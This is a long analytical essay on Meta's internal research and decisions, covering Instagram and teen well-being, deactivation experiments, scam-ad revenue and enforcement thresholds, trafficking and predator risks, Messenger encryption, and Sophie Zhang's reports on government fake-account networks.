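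Carlos Gomez Uribe, who led the feed's integrity team, wanted to limit the influence of hyperactive users. Someone who liked or shared 1,500 posts had far more influence on the rankings than someone who responded to 15, and the busiest accounts were unusually partisan. Some were active 20 hours a day, which suggested bots or people working in shifts. His proposal, "Sparing Sharing", would have reduced the spread of posts that these accounts favoured. Joel Kaplan, the policy chief, reportedly asked what would happen to a Girl Scout troop that shared a lot to sell cookies. Kaplan didn't remember the example but said he had worried about publishers with enthusiastic followers. Zuckerberg approved the proposal at a fifth of its intended strength and, according to people briefed on the meeting, asked the team not to bring him anything like it again.

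Kaplan said he was trying to bring rigour to the process, and some of the objections were reasonable. Engineers who reduce the reach of political posts can let their own politics affect their decisions, and in the United States many of the proposals would have affected conservatives more. Rosen (2020), in *Investments to Fight Polarization*, replied for Facebook that the *Journal* had picked a few rejected ideas and ignored dozens that the company adopted, such as no longer recommending groups that repeatedly broke its rules. But the first achievement on Rosen's list was the 2018 ranking change. He published the list in May 2020, a month after Stepanov's memo and more than a year after the report on the Polish parties.

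### What Instagram asked teenage girls

Facebook also owned Instagram, a photo-sharing app that about 22 million American teenagers opened each day. In 2019, an employee wrote on a slide, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021) made that sentence the best-known finding in the Haugen documents.

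The slide summarised a survey in six countries. Instagram asked each person whether they had experienced six randomly chosen problems, such as loneliness or trouble sleeping, anywhere in the past 30 days. Those who said yes might then be asked more about one of those problems, including whether Instagram had made it better, made it worse or had no impact. One in three is therefore a share of the girls who reported a body image problem and were asked that question. Facebook wrote in its notes on the slides that there were fewer than 150 of them. The sample was not random, and even a random sample of 150 would only place the true figure between about 25% and 40%.

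Raychoudhury (2021), in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*, published the rest of the results on Facebook's behalf. Of the girls with body image problems, 22% said Instagram made them feel better and 45.5% said it made no difference. On the slide's other 11 issues, more girls chose "better" than "worse". Of the girls who had felt lonely, 51% said Instagram helped and 13% said it made things worse.

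Facebook was right that the slide's headline was careless. It also stressed that the survey measured perceptions and could not show cause, but that limit also applies to the 51% who said Instagram relieved their loneliness. A girl may feel that the app cheers her up even though it keeps her awake, or blame it for unhappiness that began at school.

A separate study, the "Teen Mental Health Deep Dive", combined focus groups of 40 teenagers with an online survey. Fitton, Read and Thompson (2022), in *Understanding Instagram's Deep Dive into Teen Mental Health*, count 1,221 American and 1,282 British participants in the survey. They found that the slides presenting the study left out details of the procedure and sometimes merged two questions into one chart without explaining how. The teenagers in the focus groups blamed Instagram for rising anxiety and depression without being prompted, but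 staff seem to have recruited them partly because they had such problems.

This research established that some girls believed Instagram was hurting them and that executives had been told this, but not how many girls Instagram actually hurt. The *Journal* reported that in 2021 Facebook surveyed tens of thousands of people and matched their answers to what they had seen and for how long, which was a much better design.

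Facebook's public statements were less balanced than its internal research. In March 2021 Zuckerberg told Congress that using social apps to connect with people can benefit mental health. Mosseri, by then head of Instagram, told reporters in May that the app's effect on teenagers was probably "quite small". When two senators asked for the internal studies in August, Facebook sent six pages that did not include them.

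Instagram's remedies were mild. Teenagers had said that counts of "likes" made them anxious, so Instagram tested hiding the counts and found no change in overall well-being. Executives still recommended making this an option, partly because the press and parents would see it as a sign that Instagram cared, and it launched in May 2021. "Take a Break", a reminder that users had to switch on, followed later that year. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Instagram took ‘don’t ask, don’t tell’ approach to kids, former engineer testifies* that Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director, compared the reminder to an airbag that drivers must turn on every time they get into the car.

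### Béjar's survey of bad experiences

Béjar had worked on bullying at Facebook until 2015 and returned as a consultant to Instagram from 2019 to 2021. In 2021 he and his colleagues stopped asking whether Instagram affected people's mental health and asked what had happened to them there in the past week. The survey covered more than 200,000 users. The Next Web's *‘The young ones are the best ones’* gives the answers from those aged 13 to 15:

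- 27% had witnessed bullying.
- 21% had compared themselves with others and felt worse.
- 13% had received unwanted sexual advances.
- 12.8% had seen violent content.
- 8.4% had seen content about self-harm.

Facebook's public figure was much lower. For the third quarter of 2021, it reported that bullying and harassment made up 0.05% to 0.06% of what people viewed on Instagram. The two figures could both be accurate, because a teenager who sees 200 posts a day would, at the lower rate, come across bullying about once every ten days, which is often enough for a quarter of teenagers to see some in a given week. The public figure also counted only posts that broke Facebook's rules, and a cruel remark or a stranger's advance may not. Few parents who read the public figure would have guessed that one teenager in four saw bullying in a week.

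Survey respondents decided for themselves what counted as bullying, and those with complaints may have been more likely to answer. The survey is still stronger evidence than the body image study, because teenagers can report whether a stranger recently propositioned them more reliably than they can identify what caused their depression.

Béjar sent the results to senior executives, including Chris Cox, the chief product officer, and argued that Instagram should set targets for reducing these experiences. He later told Congress that its leaders made no meaningful changes. The company, renamed Meta in October 2021, points to the time limits it introduced in 2018 and the more restricted Teen Accounts it launched in 2024. Béjar has testified against Meta in three trials, so he is not a neutral source, but his case does not depend on his memory because the survey and his emails date from 2021.

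### "The Young Ones Are The Best Ones"

Other research treated children as future customers. At a federal trial in Oakland in August 2026, lawyers for four states showed jurors an internal Meta study called "Long Term Retention: The Young Ones Are The Best Ones". The study covered children aged roughly 10 to 12 and concluded that people who start younger are more likely to stay and bring in revenue, according to *'Profits won.' The child safety trial against Meta kicks off* (Ruwitch, 2026). In a 2016 email, someone at the company had described "teen time spent" as its overall goal for Instagram. Jurors in Los Angeles had earlier seen a 2018 memo that urged Meta to "bring them in as tweens" and a 2020 review of how often 11-year-olds came back to Facebook, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Trial*.

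Meta's rules bar anyone under 13. In Tech Brew's *Meta’s what-if for tweens* (2026), Meta said its ideas for tween products came from brainstorms over a decade ago. It said it never launched them, but that they informed Messenger Kids, which parents control.

None of these documents shows that Instagram harmed a child. The retention study doesn't prove that starting young makes people stay, because the children keenest on an app may join it youngest. But the documents weaken the argument that Meta couldn't know who was under 13, since it could somehow work out, perhaps afterwards, which of its users had been 11. Béjar testified that the company had "no goals, no metrics" for finding such children, although he had found tens of thousands of them in his own research. He also said that staff bonuses depended mostly on how many people used the products and for how long. That would help explain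 why a proposal that reduced engagement needed so much more evidence than one that raised it.

### YouTube, Twitter and TikTok

Other platforms also ranked posts by engagement, and some of their staff reached similar conclusions. In 2012 YouTube set a target of a billion hours of viewing a day, which it reached in 2016. Mark Bergen of Bloomberg reported in 2019 that employees had proposed that YouTube stop recommending conspiracy videos that came close to breaking its rules, and that managers put engagement first. YouTube adopted such a policy in January 2019. It later said that Americans were spending 70% less time on borderline videos recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. Annie Chen and colleagues (2023) tracked the browsing of 1,181 Americans in 2020 and found that YouTube rarely recommended extremist channels to people who weren't already following such channels. Their data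 don't cover what YouTube recommended before the new policy, but they suggest that a platform can fix this kind of design harm and stay in business.

When Twitter introduced a ranked timeline in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on the old one, which showed the newest tweets first. Ferenc Huszár and colleagues, several of them Twitter employees, used this group to study how ranking affected the reach of politicians' tweets in seven countries. In six of them, ranking increased the reach of the mainstream right more than that of the mainstream left. Twitter published the result in October 2021 and said it didn't know the cause. The Shorenstein Center's *Social media is designed to create strong emotions* describes a later study by outside researchers, in which 62% of the political tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm expressed anger, compared with 52% of those in a timeline sorted by date.

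The evidence on TikTok, an app that shows short videos one after another, comes mainly from lawsuits. In October 2024 reporters at National Public Radio read internal documents that Kentucky had failed to black out properly in its complaint. In a TikTok test, a prompt that appeared after 60 minutes cut teenagers' average daily use from 108.5 minutes to 107. A project manager wrote that reducing time spent was not the goal, and one measure of success was better press coverage. TikTok replied that the state had picked misleading quotations. Researchers at University College London and the University of Kent set up new accounts and found that the share of misogynistic videos rose fourfold in five days, although a handful of test accounts can't show what typical teenagers see.

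### Whether people feel better when they stop

In 2020, Facebook began Project Mercury, a study with the survey firm Nielsen that tested whether people feel worse when they leave Facebook, as they should if connecting there improves well-being. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) quotes documents saying that people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Facebook ended the project and did not publish the results. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Meta Accused of Concealing Research on Social Media’s Mental Health Impact* reports that one researcher wrote privately that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison", and that another employee compared silence about it to the conduct of tobacco companies.

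Meta's spokesman Andy Stone answered that Mercury was a pilot to test whether the company could overcome "expectation effects", and that it could not (quoted in Legal Reader). People who have heard that Facebook is bad for them may report feeling better simply because they have quit. This is a real problem because participants know they have quit, but it affects every study of this kind, and larger ones have found results in the same direction.

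Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, paid people to deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the American elections of November 2018 and compared them with others who had been equally willing to deactivate. For the 2020 election, Meta paid for much larger experiments with outside academics, who took no money from the company and had the final say over what they published. Allcott and colleagues (2025) used one of these experiments to measure the emotional effects of leaving Facebook or Instagram. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) altered what people saw in their feeds, and Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2023) showed people less content from like-minded friends, groups and pages.

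| Study | Change | Participants | Result, in standard deviations (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allcott, 2020 | Four weeks without Facebook | About 1,700 | Well-being up 0.09, political polarisation down 0.16, knowledge of the news down 0.19 |
| Allcott, 2025 | Six weeks without Facebook | 19,857 | Emotional state up 0.06 |
| Allcott, 2025 | Six weeks without Instagram | 15,585 | Emotional state up 0.04 |
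| Guess, 2023 | Newest posts first for three months | 23,391 on Facebook, 21,373 on Instagram | No significant change in polarisation |
| Guess, 2023 | No reshared posts for three months | About 23,000 on Facebook | Less knowledge of the news, no significant change in polarisation |
| Nyhan, 2023 | About a third less from like-minded sources | 23,377 on Facebook | No measurable change in attitudes |

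The emotional effects are small. A gain of 0.09 standard deviations would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. But Zuckerberg had promised an effect in the opposite direction, and both experiments on leaving Facebook took place after the ranking change that was supposed to produce that effect.

Users also valued the product. In the 2018 study, the typical participant wanted about $100 to give up Facebook for four weeks. But such figures partly reflect a wish not to be the only one missing, rather than enjoyment. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) found that American students wanted $47 on average to leave Instagram for four weeks on their own, but would have paid $10 to have everyone at their university leave it, themselves included. Instagram's own researchers had heard much the same from teenagers, who disliked how long they spent on the app but felt they had to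 be there.

The results on polarisation support Meta more. Facebook (2021) had already argued that political content was only 6% of what people saw, and that in some countries polarisation was rising before Facebook existed. The 2020 experiments show that changing one person's feed for three months does little to that person's opinions, but they can't show what would happen if Facebook changed everyone's feed. The Polish party turned to negative posts because the ranking rewarded them across a whole country, and changing the feeds of 23,000 Americans would not have stopped it. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues (2024) also pointed out that Facebook took emergency measures around the election which reduced unreliable news in the ordinary feed, so the comparison group saw less of it than usual.

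### The dispute over teenagers

All of these experiments enrolled adults, and researchers disagree about what the evidence on adolescents means. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019) analysed surveys of more than 350,000 teenagers and calculated that digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. The psychologists Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt replied that this figure combined boys with girls and social media with television. When they and their colleagues looked only at girls and social media, they found correlations of roughly 0.1 to 0.2, which would explain 1% to 4% of the variation.

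A correlation of either size doesn't establish the cause, since unhappy girls may turn to their phones. Candice Odgers, a psychologist whom Feifer quotes, found that most teenagers said social media or their phones harmed them, but that their actual use had little or no connection with objective measures. The journalist Anya Kamenetz, who interviewed Odgers, argues that news coverage and disapproving adults have led teenagers to believe that social media is bad for them. If Kamenetz is right, Instagram's surveys overstated the harm. Haidt and Twenge put more weight on the rise in depression and self-harm among girls since about 2012, when smartphones and Instagram spread, but too many other things changed in those years for the timing to prove much.

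Some better evidence of cause comes from slightly older people. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) compared American colleges that Facebook reached at different times between 2004 and 2006, and found that students' mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations after it arrived. Facebook had no "like" button then and for most of that time no News Feed, so ranking can't explain the result, and social comparison seems the likelier cause. In Allcott's 2025 study, the gain from leaving Instagram was largest among women aged 18 to 24, at about 0.11 standard deviations.

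Orben said in The Atlantic's *No One Knows Exactly What Social Media Is Doing to Teens* (2024) that much of the trouble was that the science was not yet precise enough. An average effect close to zero can also hide a minority whom an app harms badly and another whom it helps. Identifying these groups requires records of what each teenager saw, which the companies have but outside researchers mostly lack. Przybylski, whose institute's studies Facebook executives liked to cite in public, told the *Journal* in 2021 that the companies should open that data to independent scientists.

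## 2018 to 2026: What Meta's documents say about scammers, traffickers and predators

Fraud leaves payments and complaints behind, so Meta's staff could measure it more easily than an app's effect on a teenager's mood. In November 2025, Reuters' *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads* described internal documents that the company's finance, lobbying, engineering and safety divisions had written since 2021. In late 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods, such as illegal online casinos. Staff also estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud. That was an average of four or five for each of Meta's roughly 3.35 billion daily users. The higher-risk ads brought in about $7 billion a year.

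Meta's spokesman Andy Stone replied that the documents gave "a selective view" and that the 10% figure was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. He declined to give a corrected figure, but Rima Amin, a security policy manager at Meta, gave one at a London advertising conference in early 2026. According to The Media Leader's *Meta admits revenue from fraud and scam ads* (2026), she said that Meta had deliberately "cast a wide net" that included merely suspicious ads and honest ads that scammers had copied, and that "real scams" might have supplied 3% to 4% of revenue. Meta's revenue in 2024 was $164.5 billion, so that share would be between $4.9 billion and $6.6 billion, not far below the $7 billion in the documents. These lower figures are safer to use than the $16 billion, which mixes fraud with gambling and other banned goods.

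Scammers also reached people without paying for ads, through hijacked accounts, false dating profiles and free classified listings. Meta's staff estimated that there were 22 billion of these attempts a day. A hacker took over the Facebook account of a recruiter for Canada's air force and used it to promote a cryptocurrency investment. Mike Lavery, a former army officer who had worked with her, lost C$40,000. The recruiter estimated that Meta received more than 100 reports before it took the account down, by which time at least four other military colleagues had lost money. In 2023, Meta's safety staff had calculated that users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week about scammers messaging them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of them.

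### How Meta treated a suspected scammer

Reuters and its follow-up stories make it possible to reconstruct the rules for advertisers:

1. An advertiser opens an account with an email address or phone number, a name and a date of birth. In most countries Meta doesn't have to check them.
2. Advertisers compete for space in an automated auction. Before the bidding, Meta's software estimates the probability that each one is committing fraud.
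3. If the estimate is at least 95%, Meta bans the advertiser.
4. If it is lower but still suggests a likely scammer, the advertiser can stay but has to pay more to win an auction. Meta introduced these "penalty bids" in 2024.
5. Meta blocked a small advertiser only after at least eight flags for financial fraud. Some of the biggest spenders could collect more than 500 strikes.
6. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take measures that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue.

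Suppose the software accurately estimates that each of 100 advertisers has a 90% chance of being a scammer. About 90 of them are scammers, and Meta bans none. Suppose also that the penalty counts each dollar of a suspect's bid as 80 cents. To beat a bakery's bid of $10, the suspect has to offer more than $12.50. If he pays that, users see the scam instead of the bakery's ad, and Meta earns at least $2.50 more.

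Stone said the penalty was meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that in tests scam reports fell and total advertising revenue fell slightly. If so, Meta did not introduce the penalty just to make money from fraud. A high threshold for bans is also defensible, since banning all 100 advertisers would ban about ten honest businesses, some of which may depend on Facebook for their customers. But Meta could have held suspicious advertisers' ads until they proved their identity. This would have taken an honest business an afternoon and stopped any scammer who lacked convincing false papers.

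The revenue limit is harder to defend. It was 0.15% of revenue, about $135 million out of $90 billion, and it included money lost when the team blocked honest ads by mistake. If real scams supplied 3% of revenue, the team could remove at most 5% of that income. Stone said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Meta's own targets partly support him, because the company planned to cut scams and banned goods from 10.1% of revenue to 7.3% by the end of 2025, which would cost far more than 0.15%. The manager in charge nevertheless treated the number as a constraint, writing to the team, "We have specific revenue guardrails."

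Scam ads are a misuse of Meta's platforms, but Meta's software can direct them to the people most likely to fall for them and suggest more persuasive wording. Its personalisation system tries to show users ads that match their interests, so people who click on one scam ad are likely to see more. For a later story, the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz placed ads asking whether people wanted to earn 10% a week, and told everyone who answered that the offer was a test. Meta's AI tool suggested new wording for the ads, including "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and a promise of steady income from "our proven system".

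### Revenue, fines and victims' losses

In a document from November 2024, Meta's staff compared the income from fraud with the penalties for it. Ads that presented "higher legal risk", such as those impersonating a brand or public figure, earned the company $3.5 billion every six months. Elsewhere, staff expected fines of up to $1 billion, which these ads would earn back in about 52 days. According to the November document, the income almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads", and the company's leaders had decided to act only when regulation was imminent. Stone denied that this was Meta's policy.

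The comparison leaves out the people who lost money. Scammers who take less from victims than they spend on ads will soon stop advertising. Those who pay Meta $7 billion a year therefore probably take more than that from victims, and most of what they pay Meta is probably the victims' money. The estimate is rough, because some of the suspected scammers were honest and some scammers pay with stolen cards.

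| Item | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's yearly revenue from ads of higher legal risk | $7 billion | Internal document |
| Fines it expected | Up to $1 billion | Internal document |
| What remains for Meta | $6 billion or more | Subtraction, if the fines fall in a single year |
| Victims' losses to the same advertisers | Probably over $7 billion | Inference from the advertisers' need to make a profit |
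| Possible cost if Meta had to cover users' scam losses in Europe and Britain | Up to $9.3 billion | Internal analysis |

Tolerating the ads was profitable in Meta's accounts, but the $6 billion gain disappears once victims' losses are counted, because they lose more than Meta earns. Meta's staff calculated that liability in Europe and Britain alone could cost the company more than these ads earned worldwide in a year, though that figure covers users' losses to scams in general, not only to ads.

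Reported losses are much lower. The FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026) puts Americans' reported losses to scams that began on social media at $2.1 billion in 2025, and notes that most victims never report to the government. Security Boulevard's *U.S. Consumers Lost $2.1 Billion in Social Media Scams in 2025* (2026) attributes $794 million of this to Facebook, $425 million to WhatsApp and $234 million to Instagram. Reported losses on these three Meta services total about $1.45 billion, already more than the fines the company expected.

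### Checking who the advertisers are

Meta knew that verifying advertisers was a remedy that worked. In 2018, after Russian operators posing as Americans bought ads, Facebook began requiring anyone placing political ads in the United States to provide an identity document and confirm an American address. Rob Leathern, who oversaw that work, expected the company to extend the checks to other advertisers. Google announced in 2020 that it would verify all its advertisers, and by 2025 it had verified more than 90% of them.

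Meta's staff estimated that verifying everyone would cost about $2 billion and might reduce the company's revenue by up to 4.8%, according to a December 2025 Reuters story reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. They thought Meta could introduce the checks in any country in less than six weeks. Meta chose a "reactive only" stance, accepting universal verification only where lawmakers required it.

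Taiwan required Meta to verify advertisers. Regulators threatened a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam ad, and Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its profit in Taiwan. Meta then hurried to comply. Taiwan's digital ministry reported that investment scam ads fell by 96%. Meta's own tests found that verification in Taiwan and Singapore reduced scam ads by up to 29%. The ministry's figure covers only one kind of scam, and Taiwan had also set up a reporting portal and its own software for scanning ads. Much of the problem moved to other countries, because Meta showed the blocked advertisers' ads there. Staff noted that revenue had shifted to those countries, and that "This would go for harm as well."

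In Japan, Meta found another way to satisfy officials. Staff learned which names and keywords regulators typed into Meta's public library of ads, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scams they found. They wanted such ads to be "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Stone answered that an ad deleted from the library also disappears from the platform, so users benefit. Each deletion does help users, but deleting the scams that regulators were likely to find also gave regulators a misleading picture of how many remained. Meta added the method to a "general global playbook" for delaying verification rules, although Stone denied that the company had tried to stall or weaken regulation.

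Meta also had evidence from China, where the government blocks its apps but lets companies advertise on them to foreigners. Indicator, a publication about online deception, cites an earlier internal study that found nearly 30% of ads from China-based advertisers broke at least one Facebook policy. In 2024, these advertisers brought in $18.4 billion, and Meta calculated that 19% of it came from scams, gambling, pornography and other banned content. A special team cut that share to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then asked the team to pause "as a result of Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck", according to a staff document, and later disbanded it. By mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%.

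Stone said that the team was always temporary, and that Zuckerberg had not ordered its closure but had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere. Reuters could not establish exactly what Zuckerberg did. In May 2025 staff found 800 advertising accounts that had run $28 million of prohibited ads in a month, mostly through accounts with special protection from removal. When someone asked whether Meta would punish the Chinese agencies that controlled the accounts, a colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". Stone said the figures weren't final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

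Fraud by advertisers was foreseeable well before 2018. Google's filing had described a different kind of advertising fraud in 2004. By 2022, Meta's staff had foreseen that fraud by advertisers would grow and had recorded a "lack of investment" in detecting it, while the company classed scam ads as a "low severity" problem. In October 2024, executives presented Zuckerberg with a moderate plan that focused on countries where regulators might soon act. The evidence that Meta discounted the risk is stronger here than for Myanmar, because staff had counted the harm, tested remedies and written down what they would cost. Meta set targets for improvement, but it still planned for scams and banned goods to supply 5.8% of revenue in 2027, more than half their estimated share in 2024.

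### Verification, lawsuits and the European Commission

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would expand verification so that verified advertisers would bring in 90% of its advertising revenue by the end of the year, up from 70%. The rest would come from low-risk businesses, "like your local ice cream shop". This is a large change from the reactive stance, though the unverified 10% could still include scams that supply 3% to 4% of revenue. Success will depend on whether Meta can distinguish low-risk businesses from scammers posing as them.

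Meta also reported removing 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone complained. That total isn't comparable with the 15 billion a day, which counts views, so a single ad could account for a million views. It also doesn't measure how many scam ads remained.

Several plaintiffs have used the leaked figures against Meta. The attorney general of the US Virgin Islands sued in December 2025, and Wagner (2026), in *Santa Clara County is suing Meta over allegations it profited*, reported a similar suit by the Californian county in May. The Next Web's *Santa Clara County sues Meta over scam ads on Facebook and Instagram* reports that the county wants restitution for Californians, and that a month earlier Meta had itself sued advertisers for impersonating celebrities. In September, three users who had lost money to cryptocurrency schemes also sued Meta, according to MediaPost's *Meta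 Sued Over Crypto Scams* (2026).

On 3 December 2026 the European Commission, the European Union's executive, announced a preliminary finding that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act, a law on how platforms manage risks to users. The law requires Meta to assess these risks every year. The Commission complained that the risk from scam ads "was identified and remained largely unchanged" over Meta's first four reports for Facebook and Instagram (Smalley, *European Commission*, 2026). If that is right, the reports show that Meta foresaw the harm. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings (ABC News, *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads*, 2026) and can still contest them. The maximum fine is 6% of yearly revenue, or more than $12 billion, which would overturn the calculation of November 2024.

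### Seventeen strikes

Traffickers also use Meta's services to recruit and sell people. In 2019 a BBC investigation found users selling domestic workers in the Gulf through Instagram and other apps, and Apple threatened to remove Facebook's apps from its App Store. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that a Facebook researcher, summarising the episode, asked whether the company had known of the problem before the BBC and Apple raised it, and began the answer with "Yes."

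The best-known claim about sex trafficking comes from Vaishnavi Jayakumar, Instagram's former head of safety and wellbeing, who testified in a lawsuit by American school districts. *Meta's Child Sex-Trafficking Problem*, published in Jonathan Haidt's newsletter After Babel, quotes her explaining what staff called a "17x" rule. An account could incur "16 violations for prostitution and sexual solicitation", and Meta would suspend it on the 17th. She called this "a very high strike threshold" by industry standards.

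Her testimony appears in *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), in which six school districts argued that their claims against Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube should go to a jury. At that stage, the districts only had to show that there were real disputes about the facts. They also cite internal documentation that they say confirms the rule. They apply the number to the "trafficking of humans for sex", but Jayakumar's explanation mentions prostitution and solicitation, which can include an adult offering sex independently. Seventeen chances would be less shocking in that case, but if the same rule covered both, an account advertising a child could stay up just as long.

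Meta called the brief's quotations cherry-picked and has said that it now removes accounts as soon as it finds they are involved in trafficking. It has not publicly explained who chose the earlier threshold or why, and the public record doesn't show whether executives had approved it. Meta had foreseen by 2019 at the latest that traffickers would use its services. It gave that danger too little weight by tolerating 16 violations, unless it had a separate, faster way to remove traffickers.

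The amount of harm is much less certain. The newsletter After Babel cites the Human Trafficking Institute's count of victims in American federal sex trafficking cases from 2019 to 2023. Of the 949 whose place of recruitment was known, 215, or about 23%, were recruited on Facebook or Instagram. The newsletter also estimates that traffickers recruit at least 100,000 minors a year on Meta's services. That estimate is much weaker evidence than the count, because it depends on two local studies, one of which found nine times as much trafficking per person as the other, and on the assumption that federal cases are typical. Online recruitment may be overrepresented in those cases because it leaves messages that prosecutors can use.

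### Recommending children to adults

Instagram suggests accounts that a user may want to follow. Software that looks for accounts like the ones a person already follows will suggest more children's accounts to an adult who follows children, whatever the adult's reason for following them.

According to After Babel, Meta's researchers recommended in 2019 that teenagers' accounts be private by default, partly to prevent unwanted sexual messages. Executives asked the growth team how this would affect engagement, then delayed the change. In 2020 researchers returned with a more detailed plan, which Meta shelved. The growth team had estimated that the change would lose Instagram 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year. It would also have prevented 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day in direct messages, or almost two billion a year, about 1,300 for each teenager lost. Many of these may have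 been only annoying, but if even a small share were sexual approaches to children, the number would be large.

In 2021 Instagram introduced a weaker version for new users under 16 and stopped adults from messaging minors who didn't follow them. Adults could get around the messaging restriction by claiming to be teenagers. Unwanted sexual advances were still common in Béjar's survey that summer. Meta made teenagers' accounts private more generally when it launched Teen Accounts in September 2024.

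The claims in this part of the brief have different kinds of support:

| Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Instagram recommended "nearly 2 million minors" to predators in three months | A 2023 document quoted in part; "adult groomers" seems to be the plaintiffs' phrase |
| It recommended 1.4 million potential violators to teenagers in one day | The plaintiffs' summary of a 2022 internal audit |
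| Private accounts would "likely smash engagement" | A quoted document |
| The change would lose 1.5 million teenagers and prevent 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day | The plaintiffs' summaries of internal estimates |
| Meta's leaders knowingly exposed teenagers to predators for profit | Critics' inference from all of the above |

The word "potential" means that Meta suspected these people of inappropriate contact with children, and some of them would have been innocent. However, a company needs less proof to stop recommending someone to a 13-year-old than to ban him, since he would keep his account and lose only those recommendations.

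If the plaintiffs' summaries are accurate, Meta foresaw this harm by 2019 and discounted it until at least 2021. Its researchers had identified the danger and a remedy, and the recorded objection to the remedy was about growth. A complete file might contain better reasons, such as that some teenagers wanted a public audience for their music or art, but those teenagers could have switched the setting back.

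In 2025, Béjar and the research group Cybersecurity for Democracy tested 47 of the 53 safety features for teenagers and judged 64% of those tested ineffective or no longer available. Meta said their report misrepresented its work, but anyone with a test account can repeat this kind of check.

### The dispute over encrypting messages

In March 2019 Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would encrypt private messages from end to end, so that only the sender and recipient could read them. He acknowledged misuse more frankly than in his 2012 letter, writing that encryption also protects "the privacy of people doing bad things" and naming child exploitation, terrorism and extortion.

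Some Meta executives thought the plan to encrypt Messenger was wrong. Reuters reported in February 2026 on internal messages from New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta, which went to trial that year. In March 2019 Monika Bickert, the head of content policy, had written to a colleague, "We are about to do a bad thing as a company," and called it "so irresponsible". A briefing document from February 2019 contained an estimate that encrypting Messenger would have cut reports of child sexual abuse imagery to the American clearing house from 18.4 million in a year to 6.4 million. Antigone Davis, the head of safety, was worried that predators could find children through Facebook and then move the conversation to Messenger.

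In October 2019 the American, British and Australian governments gave the same warning in an open letter. They asked Facebook not to go ahead with encryption without a way to keep users safe, and predicted the loss of about 12 million reports a year. Meta made encryption the default on Messenger in December 2023. Stone said Meta had built new safety features first because of the concerns Bickert and Davis raised, including limits on adults messaging teenagers they weren't connected to.

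There are more reports than children involved. Facebook examined the material it had reported in two months of 2020 and found that more than 90% was the same as or similar to earlier material, and that copies of six videos made up more than half. But a duplicate can lead the police to someone who is abusing a child. Encryption also hides new images and the conversations in which adults approach children.

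Everyone involved foresaw this harm, including Zuckerberg, who described it in public. It is much less clear that Meta discounted it than in the case of private accounts for teenagers. Encryption protects dissidents from police, women from violent former partners who get into company systems, and everyone from thieves. Facebook had seen in Tunisia in 2011 how an unprotected connection could harm its users. Bickert may have been right that the 2019 plan was irresponsible. The four years of work that followed count in Meta's favour, though they can't restore its ability to look for abuse in messages that nobody reports.

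### Sophie Zhang and governments' fake accounts

Meta also had to decide which countries its staff would focus on. Sophie Zhang, a data scientist at the company, worked on fake engagement, such as likes from accounts that don't belong to real people. On her last day, in September 2020, she posted a memo for her colleagues, and BuzzFeed News published parts of it that month. She wrote that in three years she had found "multiple blatant attempts by foreign national governments" to mislead their own citizens on a vast scale.

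Facebook let one person run many pages, which are meant for businesses and public figures, and a page could like and comment on posts. In Honduras, people gave hundreds of pages human names and photographs and used them to praise President Juan Orlando Hernández. In Azerbaijan, the ruling party used thousands of pages to harass the opposition. Zhang wrote that Facebook's leaders took nine months to act on the Honduran pages, and that the company didn't start investigating the Azerbaijani ones until a year after she reported them.

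She did much of this in her spare time. A manager joked that most of the world outside the West was the Wild West, with her as "the part-time dictator". She had no training in Honduran or Azerbaijani politics. She wrote that she had blood on her hands because she had to choose which countries to pursue. At a 2020 meeting, colleagues told her that anything that appeared in *The New York Times* or *The Washington Post* would get higher priority.

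Internal figures that *The Wall Street Journal* published a year later fit her account. In 2020, employees and contractors spent more than 3.2 million hours finding, labelling or removing false and misleading posts. Only 13% of that time went to posts from outside the United States, though over 90% of Facebook's monthly users lived outside the United States and Canada. Outside the United States, they spent almost three times as many hours on "brand safety", which includes keeping ads away from posts that advertisers dislike. Facebook said a similar internal figure left out its outside fact-checkers, many of whom worked in other countries.

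Guy Rosen, Facebook's vice president for integrity, replied that Zhang had described fake likes, and that the company puts the most urgent and harmful threats first. "Fake likes is not one of them," he wrote. His argument is somewhat persuasive for Honduras, where much of the activity expressed approval, but much less so for Azerbaijan, where the comments abused journalists and opposition politicians.

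Zhang had a reason to be critical because Facebook had fired her. But she wrote for colleagues who could have contradicted her, and she turned down a severance payment of about $64,000 so that she could speak freely. Facebook also confirmed the main points of her account. It removed the Honduran network in July 2019 and linked the pages to people who managed social media for the government, and it removed the Azerbaijani network in October 2020.

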